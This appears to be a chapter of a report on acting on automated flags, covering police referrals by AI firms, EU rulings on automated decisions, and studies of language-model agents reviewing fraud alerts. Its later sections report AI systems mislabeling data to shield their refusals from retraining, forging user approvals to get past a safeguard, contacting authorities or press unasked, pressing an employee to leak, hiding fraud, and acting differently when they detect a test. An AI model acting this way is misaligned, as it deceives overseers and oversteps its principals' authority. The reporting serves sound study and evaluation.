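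OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian man, a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around June 20, so his referral wasn't among the 200 from the third quarter. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently the one in which the deputy read two months of messages.

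Even two clear successes wouldn't show how the other referrals turned out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that outsiders can't independently check OpenAI's total. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing the number of flags or mistaken referrals. Anthropic's known total comes from police records that journalists obtained, which cover only one city.

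### The dispute over a duty to warn

People who think AI companies should have to report dangerous users often compare the companies with therapists. The comparison is based on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

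The psychologist in the Tarasoff case did tell the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff. A call to the police therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and one call might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. When a user names an intended victim, warning that person may be more useful than reporting the user to a distant police force.

A therapist also knows much more about a patient than a reviewer knows about a chatbot user. The therapist can ask what the patient meant, notice his tone and see him again next week. The reviewer has an exact record of what the user typed, which a therapist usually lacks, but may not know whether it was a joke, fiction or a plan. A duty modelled on the therapist's would hold companies to a standard developed for close professional relationships.

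This is harder because attacks are rare. Suppose that in one quarter 10 million users write something that sounds violent, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 1% of the other users, which is about 100,000 harmless people. The table compares two invented teams of reviewers.

| | Lenient team | Strict team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged attackers it refers | 90% | 50% |
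| Share of flagged harmless users it refers | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attackers referred | 81 | 45 |
| Harmless users referred | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Attackers missed, including by the software | 19 | 55 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 7.5% | 31% |

The lenient team finds 36 more attackers and reports about 900 more harmless people, or 25 for each extra attacker. If a referral leads to a quiet visit by trained officers, a chance to stop a shooting is well worth 25 unnecessary visits. If it leads to an armed raid, a felony charge or 54 days in custody, the harm to harmless people is very great, and some of the 25 could be injured. As with reports of child abuse images, the right threshold depends on what the police do next, which the company can't control and may not know.

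Lawsuits will probably push companies to report users more readily. The families and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting can sue OpenAI over a report it didn't make. A user whom police visited for no good reason has less to gain from suing and may not want the publicity. A legal duty to warn that punished only missed threats would add to this pressure. A better duty would also require companies to send enough of the conversation for the police to judge it, say how sure their reviewers are, and publish how their referrals turned out.

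Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. The oracore.dev article *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues against OpenAI's caution but acknowledges that over-reporting could silence users who want to talk about their mental health. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may be willing to tell a chatbot before anyone else, but he may tell nobody if he fears that a stranger will send the police. Nobody knows how often this happens, and the people affected are unlikely to come forward.

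Companies can respond in milder ways than calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and to pause the account if this keeps happening. A pause is easy to reverse, so software can reasonably start one on weaker evidence than a police referral needs. But a pause may also cut off a person in crisis from the only conversation they are having, and it doesn't warn the people around them.

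Therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment begins. When a conversation first turns to violence, a chatbot could similarly tell the user that staff may read it and may contact the police. Some people planning real attacks would then stop writing to the chatbot, and the company would lose those warnings. But the Florida woman, if she did think of Claude as a diary, would have known that someone else might read what she wrote.

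## SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's highest court rejected a version of an argument that can arise when one organization produces a flag and another acts on it. Each can say that the other made the decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A low score works like a flag, even though it isn't an accusation, because lenders usually respond by refusing the loan.

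### A refusal that nobody could explain

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in general terms. It would not reveal which facts went into the score or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

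The lender could not have told her much more, because lenders generally receive the score without the calculation behind it. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

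### Why the score was a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats this as three conditions:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
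- **It is solely automated.** Nobody disputed that software produced the score.
- **It has a serious effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that a score is itself a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The court also relied on what would happen if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, so OQ could not demand an explanation from the company that calculated her score. The lender might be bound by Article 22, but it could not explain a calculation it had never seen, so splitting the work between two companies would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from either.

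This second argument is more persuasive. In ordinary speech, SCHUFA did not decide to refuse the loan. But if the court had kept to that meaning and required lenders to get an explanation from the score's supplier, each applicant's rights would have depended on a contract between two companies that might both prefer to keep the calculation secret.

### How much reliance is "strongly"

The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it draws "strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision at one bank and one factor among several at another. But the agency has to give people some of the required information before it knows how a customer will use the score. US credit reporting law avoids this problem by requiring agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

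If an AI agent follows a fraud flag in almost all cases, its power to depart from the flag probably would not by itself stop the flag from counting as the decision. The court looked at what banks did with low scores, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the banks had to follow them.

But the share of flags an agent follows is a poor measure of how much it relies on them. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 flags, of which 950 are right. The first investigates every case and clears 45 of the 50 innocent people, along with five guilty ones by mistake. The second freezes every account except the 50 with the largest balances. If balances have nothing to do with fraud, it clears only two or three innocent people. Both agents follow 95% of their flags, but the first wrongly freezes five accounts and the second about 47.

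An operator can measure an AI agent's reliance on a flag more directly by rerunning the same cases without the flag. The first agent would still find evidence against most of the guilty account holders, while the second would have no reason to freeze anyone. The court didn't prescribe this test, but it would fit the judgment's other description of the score, as playing a "determining role". The test is much harder to run with human staff because they remember the cases.

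### What Article 22 then requires

The court read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A solely automated decision with serious effects is lawful only on one of three grounds:

- it is necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organization that decides how to use personal data
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards
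- the person has explicitly consented

An organization that relies on the first or third ground must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on the second, the authorizing law must provide safeguards, and the court held that these include the same three rights. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

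A company that supplies fraud flags could find it hard to meet any of these grounds. It usually has no contract with the people it flags. It could argue that their contract with the bank is enough, because the GDPR refers to a contract with "a" controller, but it would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary. People under suspicion are also unlikely to have given explicit consent. The remaining ground is a specific law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes that a law may authorize.

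SCHUFA had the same difficulty. The only German provision that might authorize its scoring regulated the *use* of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would breach the prohibition.

Article 22 does not require that the person be heard before the decision takes effect. If one of the grounds applies, a bank could freeze an account on Monday and listen to its owner on Thursday. The American rules on matching benefit records, by contrast, require notice and a waiting period first.

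### What counts as an explanation

The next ruling concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found in an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

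An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave each of her characteristics, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether hers was consistent with them.

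In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of how the decision was made and why it came out as it did. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied" in terms she can understand, so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome.

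The bank could tell the woman in the opening example, in one sentence, that it would not have flagged her account if her wages had come from her previous employer. She would then know to send her new contract. An operator of a language-model agent could find this out by changing the payer in the record and running the case again. Asking the agent why it froze the account is less reliable, because a model can write a plausible reason that did not affect what it did.

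Companies often object that an explanation would help fraudsters or expose trade secrets. The court held that a company raising this objection must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. By the time of the ruling, CK had been trying to enforce a final judgment for more than five years, so the right to an explanation is of little use to someone who needs her account reopened this week.

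### How an Amsterdam court tested Uber's reviewers

Article 22 applies only if a decision is solely automated, so a company can try to avoid it by putting a person between the flag and the action. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an arrangement like this in April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for fraud.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a process in which software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. On paper this is quite a good design, but the appeal court overturned the district court's finding that humans were really involved (Fountain Court, 2023).

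For three of the drivers, the judges found that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the staff worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications or level of knowledge clear. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. The deactivation messages to these three drivers had not given details of what they had supposedly done.

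The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview is useful evidence of a real review because it can bring in facts that the software didn't have. It isn't conclusive, since an interviewer can ignore every answer. A reviewer could also use trip records to clear a driver without speaking to him. The best evidence would have been how often the Krakow team rejected the software's flags, and how often those rejections were correct. Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

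*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, cites European guidelines under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also criticizes the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. An algorithm may be crucial even when a human makes the decision, and the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation. The interviewed driver's request for information failed along with his main claim. A company can therefore reduce what it has to explain by adding a reviewer, so courts have good reason to look closely at what the reviewer does.

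The other drivers won but did not quickly get an explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not complied in two of the drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had told the drivers more about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but not about the automated part.

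### When a temporary suspension is a decision

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, these included *temporary* deactivations for suspected fraud, made without human involvement. The deactivations counted as significant because drivers can't earn anything while their accounts are blocked.

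The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) dates the violations to 2018–2022. Uber says it abandoned the policies years ago, and it plans to appeal. The fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

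If the decision stands, an operator can't assume that an automated action falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary, since its effect on the person also matters. Delaying one payment for half an hour will seldom affect anyone as seriously as losing a day's income, so a narrow hold is legally safer and less harmful.

### The rules in December 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, no longer requires one of the three grounds for most solely automated decisions. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. Organizations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

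The Act moves much of the protection to after the decision, when the harm may already have happened. But it also defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. HMRC claimed that its child benefit suspensions were not automated, because staff entered each one by hand. That claim would be hard to defend under this wording.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among EU governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).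 That draft was not final law, and the existing Article 22 applies unless the EU amends it.

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it and can disregard or override the output. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and decisions to end someone's work contract. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so SCHUFA's argument would fail under the Act as well.

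The credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the system that flagged the woman's bank account would probably not be high-risk. Article 22 would still cover a freeze that followed automatically from the flag. It would also cover a program like Michigan's MiDAS, which followed rules written by people and probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act.

These oversight duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in March that the Council, which represents EU governments, and the Parliament had both adopted positions in favor of moving the deadline to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the Council confirmed a compromise text on May 13 and committed to approving it once Parliament had voted for it.

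The strictest rule, in the EU's Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through an app. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can ask for a review. The directive also protects people who oversee automated systems from being disciplined or dismissed for doing that job. Similar protection could have helped naviHealth's coordinators, who, STAT reported, risked their jobs if they strayed from the algorithm's predictions. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law.

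This rule prevents a platform from suspending a driver automatically, even in an emergency such as when software detects that someone else is using his account, so the platform needs a person on duty at all hours to make that decision. This seems a reasonable burden where passenger safety is at stake, provided the person can act within minutes and review the evidence more fully afterwards.

### Whether an AI agent can be the human

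An AI agent's check of a flag doesn't count as human involvement, however good the check is. The agent is itself automated processing, so when a detector flags an account and an agent freezes it, the decision is solely automated. If the agent weighs the evidence independently, the company that supplied the flag can argue that nobody drew "strongly" on it. But the freeze is then the operator's own automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the freeze instead of the flag.

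The law guarantees access to a person who can hear an explanation that no record contains and make an exception that nobody planned for. A second model can't provide that, although a careful agent may clear more innocent people than a tired reviewer who accepts every flag. The people flagged presumably care most about being cleared, which is a good reason to have the agent check as well. The GDPR also separately requires organizations to keep personal data accurate.

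The table applies the Amsterdam court's approach to some possible arrangements. No court has yet ruled on most of them.

| How the operator handles a flag | Probably solely automated? |
|---|---|
| An agent checks new records, then freezes the account | Yes |
| A second agent reviews the first agent's decision | Yes |
| A person approves a list of the agent's recommendations without opening the cases | Yes |
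| A person audits a sample of freezes a week later | Yes, since nobody was involved when the accounts were frozen |
| A person reads only the agent's summary, then decides | Uncertain, and worse if the summary leaves out evidence in the customer's favor |
| A trained person with authority to refuse looks at the evidence and the customer's reply, then decides | No |

An agent can still do much of the work in the last arrangement, including collecting the records, asking the customer for her side and setting out the evidence for and against her. Uber relied on its interview with the fourth driver as proof of human involvement, but an operator will find that harder to do if the agent conducts the interview.

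The operator can also let the agent clear flags alone, because a customer whose flag is dismissed faces no adverse decision. In the opening example, the check reduced 10,940 flags to about 1,350. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 225 hours, or about 28 people working an eight-hour day. An operator that can't staff this could use narrower holds or raise fewer flags, but if it had two people approve all 1,350 cases in a day, they would have less than 45 seconds for each.

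## Experiments with AI agents that receive alerts

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents in the role that Michigan's staff and HMRC's caseworkers had, deciding whether to act on a flag. The results are mixed. In one of the most direct tests, an agent that reviewed a fraud classifier's output made more mistakes than the classifier alone.

### An investigator behind a fraud classifier

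*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) used data from PaySim, a program that imitates a real mobile-money service. The data contain 6,362,620 transactions, of which 8,213 (0.129%) are fraudulent.

Simulated data can contain artificial patterns that identify fraud. At first the classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked frauds above honest transactions. It relied on a quirk of the simulator, which made the change in the sender's balance match the amount sent almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of honest transactions. When Sharma removed the senders' balances from the data, the score fell to about 0.77.

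The agent investigated only transactions to which the classifier gave a score between 0.2 and 0.8. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in December 2024, and it had four tools for gathering evidence:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score and the five features that influenced it most
- the links between the accounts involved and other accounts
- the distance between the transaction and the most similar known frauds and known honest transactions

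The agent had to consult at least two of these, answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and write down its reasons.

Sharma tested an AI agent that received a classifier's fraud scores on 60 transactions, half of them fraudulent. Treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud gave the right answer in 43 cases (71.7%), while the agent was right in 39 (65%). The agent overruled the classifier in eight cases, correcting two errors and adding six. It gave a coherent written reason every time, so a bank could not have told from its explanations that most of its overrides were wrong.

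Eight disagreements are too few to prove that the agent was worse. If each had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. But the experiment gives no reason to think the agent was better.

### Why the agent cleared frauds

In all eight disagreements, the classifier pointed to fraud and the agent cleared the transaction. Each time, the agent reasoned that the transaction was closer to a known honest example than to a known fraud.

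One of these transactions moved 411,566.70 to an account that had started with a zero balance and had received money from nine different senders. The classifier scored it at 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and mentioned that the nine senders might be suspicious. It then cleared the transaction, which was fraudulent, because the nearest honest example was closer (at a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072).

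This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because when honest transactions outnumber frauds by hundreds to one, a fraud can easily be nearly identical to an honest transaction.

Sharma attributes the result partly to the tools, which drew on the same data as the classifier and gave the agent no independent evidence. The links between accounts came closest to being new evidence, because this version of the classifier did not use them. In the example above, they pointed towards fraud, but the agent discounted them.

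Links between accounts can help detect fraud. In a separate experiment, Sharma added 40 invented fraud rings to the data, each with five accounts passing money along. A classifier that looked at transactions one at a time caught 30 of the 39 ring transactions in the test set. A version that also used the links caught all 39. Transactions from a single ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so this doesn't show that the second version would catch a ring that wasn't in its training data.

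### How the balanced sample affects the result

Half of the agent's 60 cases were frauds, but frauds are rare even among transactions with middling scores. When Sharma scored the whole test set with the basic classifier, only 184 (0.18%) of the 103,165 transactions that scored between 0.2 and 0.8 were fraudulent.

The score of 0.677 is easy to misread because it corresponds to only about a 0.3% chance of fraud. Sharma trained the classifier to give each fraud as much weight as about 770 honest transactions, so it scores transactions as if fraudulent and honest ones were equally common. The 0.3% figure comes from converting the score to the real base rate with the rule from Elkan's paper in the opening section.

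With a realistic mix of cases, the agent's tendency to clear flags could even look like an improvement. It cleared two of the 30 honest transactions and six of the 30 frauds. If those rates held across 100,000 transactions with middling scores, the agent would miss about 36 more frauds than the classifier and clear about 6,650 more honest transactions. At the costs used in the bank example, the savings from clearing those honest transactions would far exceed the losses from the missed frauds.

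But nearly all the flags in this range would be wrong, so a program that dismissed them all without reading them would do even better. An agent is worth using only if it clears honest people more readily than it clears fraudsters, and eight overrides aren't enough to show whether this one did.

### An escalation rule written after the fact

The agent could have escalated any case to a person, but it never did. Sharma therefore tried a rule that did not leave that decision to the agent. The rule sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It escalated two of the 60 cases, and the agent had been wrong about both.

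| How the 60 cases are decided | Cases sent to a person | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |
| Agent alone | 0 | 39 of 60 (65.0%) |
| Agent, with Sharma's rule | 2 | 39 of 58 (67.2%) |
| Classifier, on the same 58 cases | 2 | 41 of 58 (70.7%) |
| Agent, with every disagreement escalated | 8 | 37 of 52 (71.2%) |

Sharma calls the rule exploratory because it came from the same 60 cases it was tested on. Two cases would be very little evidence even in a fresh sample. The rule also left 19 of the agent's errors in place, and the classifier alone would still have done better on the remaining cases.

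Escalating all eight disagreements to a person looks more useful. If that person decided all eight correctly, 45 of the 60 decisions would be right, two more than with the classifier alone. This calculation comes from the same small sample, so it needs testing on new cases as much as Sharma's rule does.

The study covers one run of one fairly old model with one set of instructions, on invented payments. A stronger model might not rely as heavily on the distance comparison. Sharma's advice to compare any investigating agent with the simplest available alternative, such as a fixed cutoff on the classifier's score, applies to stronger models too.

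### When looking things up helps

Agents have done better on alerts about possible money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) scores its systems with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of real cases found. A language model given only limited details of each alert scored 0.41, worse than conventional machine learning. With retrieved evidence, its score rose to 0.59, about the same as a detector that used the links between accounts. The full system performed best overall, with a score of 0.62.

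Most of the gain came from the evidence. This does not contradict Sharma's result, because a model without evidence is much easier to beat than a trained classifier. But the full system also beat the conventional detectors, so an agent can improve detection when it has useful evidence to read.

The same evaluation includes cases with conflicting or incomplete evidence, to measure whether the model lists what it doesn't know or makes up the missing facts. This is a good test for any agent that can freeze accounts, since it could freeze one based only on a fact it made up.

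A related mistake is to treat an empty search as proof. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an agent for computer security alerts that distinguishes finding nothing from finding evidence that the activity was harmless. HMRC made this mistake in the other direction when it treated a missing record of a return flight as evidence that a family had left the country.

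Many evaluations of investigating agents don't measure whether decisions improve. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system for investigating credit card fraud that its developers tested on 500 investigations. They looked mainly at whether the system recovered the evidence, whether its reasoning was consistent and how much text it processed. They did not measure calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Sharma's agent might well have passed a similar test of evidence and reasoning, because it retrieved all four kinds of evidence in every case and reasoned coherently, but it still made more errors than the classifier.

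### Which source a model believes

The best way to test how much an agent defers to another system is to vary only whether that system's output is correct. Liu and Gao did this with program code and found that false assurances misled models much more than false alarms did. Sharma's agent may have had the same weakness, since it gave more weight to a transaction's resemblance to an honest one than to the classifier's alarm. If so, criminals could exploit it by making their payments look like ordinary ones.

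Models also treat advice differently depending on its apparent source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models that had to choose the better predictor tended to favor an algorithm over a human expert, even after seeing figures that showed the human was more accurate. Their choices did not match the trust they expressed when asked directly, and some of these patterns have shifted in newer models.

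An agent with this bias could give a fraud score too much weight relative to a caseworker's note that the customer has just changed jobs. An operator could test for the bias by giving the agent the same case twice, attributing the note to a person one time and a program the other. Asking the agent how much it trusts the score would not reveal the problem.

### Labels that change with their consequences

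A model that acts on another model's labels normally relies on them as descriptions of the cases. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that this can be a mistake if the labelling model knows how its labels will be used.

Researchers collected 18 conversations in which a Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Other models had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

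When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that "compliant" labels would be used as bad examples, it was wrong 16.7% of the time on the same conversations. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Models from other companies were wrong 1.1% to 14.4% of the time under the first prompt. But the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models might do the same on different subjects.

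A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, largely because the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases. Most of those responses were deliberate refusals, which are much safer than confident wrong labels. Giving the models an explicit option to decline also helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time under the looser definition.

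This experiment didn't involve labelling bank accounts, but a model told that a "fraud" label will freeze someone's money might apply it less readily, or too readily in order to protect victims. Either would make the label's precision depend on its consequences. The harm of a mistake should affect what the agent does about a flag, but not its estimate of whether the flag is right. An operator can test for this effect by describing different consequences to the labelling model and seeing whether its labels change.

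Agents can also pass false approvals to each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes incidents from the company's internal use. In one, an agent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message that claimed to come from the user and said the user had written the review. The user had only said "post". A safeguard blocked the attempt.

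In another incident, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. In a third, the model was supposed to count alerts that no human had answered, but it reset the count after claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had praised its work.

These incidents were very rare. Anthropic found workarounds like the first two in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and erratic behavior like the third in fewer than 0.001%. But a busy fraud team may rely on these controls, and an invented approval makes it look on the record as if a person reviewed the case.

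### Agents that report wrongdoing unasked

An agent can also raise an alarm itself after finding what looks like a crime in its user's files. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company. Executives there planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and destroy the original trial data. A simulated user asked the model a simple question loosely related to this plan, and the model found documents that revealed it. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed two federal offices and copied in the news organization ProPublica.

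The instructions had encouraged this by telling the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions. The behavior generally appeared when the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, tools to act on it and a prompt that encouraged it to take initiative.

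Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts can include other drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems, so they aren't rates of reporting. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the 14% can't be used to estimate how often Opus 4 takes such actions in ordinary work.

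Other companies' models behave similarly. The developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench, which gives a model four internal documents from a fictional healthcare company, each more incriminating than the last, and measures how readily the model contacts the authorities or the media. Soon afterwards, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that the results suggested the behavior was less peculiar to Claude than many people had assumed. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was the most likely to report the company, according to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*.

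### Lower rates in newer models, and the opposite failure

Newer models rarely leaked information in a comparable test by Lynch and colleagues. They simulated an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety claim and had told its AI assistant to drop the subject. The model itself sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs (20 for each of 13 models), or about 3.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models once each, and the remaining six never.

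Zero leaks in 20 runs doesn't rule out a leak rate of 10%, because a model with that rate would get through 20 runs without leaking about one time in eight. The count also leaves out cases where a model persuaded a person to act. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors and, when the system blocked the email, turned to a nervous junior employee. It gave her evidence, repeatedly reminded her of the stakes and helped her word a question that she then posted to an outside channel. It also told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

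Earlier versions of the scenario, in which a human colleague played a more active part, led Opus 4.5 to disclose information more often.

In a different scenario, the founder of a failing startup had an agent on his laptop help him close the company. The files showed that he had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding the payment from investors. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped him hide it. In one run, it refused to send a misleading notice. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and then warned investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. An operator who knew the model and the situation could not have predicted which of these would happen.

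Concealment was much more common than leaking. GPT-5.5 altered company records in the founder's favor in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Rivasseau and Fung (2026) likewise found in *I must delete the evidence* that most of the 16 models they tested would suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, though some resisted well.

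Training a model never to contact outsiders would therefore address only one of the two failures. A model that refuses to help with a fraud and tells the user why avoids both, and does little damage if it has misunderstood the documents.

### What staged scenarios leave out

The scenario in the drug company test makes the company guilty of hiding deaths. A test like this can show how willing a model is to report a guilty company, but not how often it would report an innocent one. Anthropic warned in 2025 that such reporting could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. In 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, accusing someone of a crime that never happened.

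If serious fraud is as rare among companies as it was among the bank's accounts in the opening example, even agents that reported only one in every 1,000 honest companies could send more false reports than correct ones. To measure how often real models report honest companies, researchers would have to include scenarios in which damning documents have an innocent explanation, such as a draft, a training exercise or a forged email.

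Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit conversations, researchers' readings of its internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

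The post objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or by how much. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed an older Claude model's internal signs of recognizing a test, it used blackmail in about 7% of runs of one scenario, up from none. But a model that suspects a test could also act more boldly than usual, because it may think that no real person will be hurt.

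The newer audits are much larger than the 2025 one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations and scored each for unprompted leaking and for contacting third parties without the user's approval. It cautions that these scores depend on the scenarios it chose and are mainly useful for comparing models. It also says the audit covers some areas less well, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents and conversations in languages other than English. An agent that processes fraud flags for an international bank could easily do all three.

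## Proposals for how agents should decide

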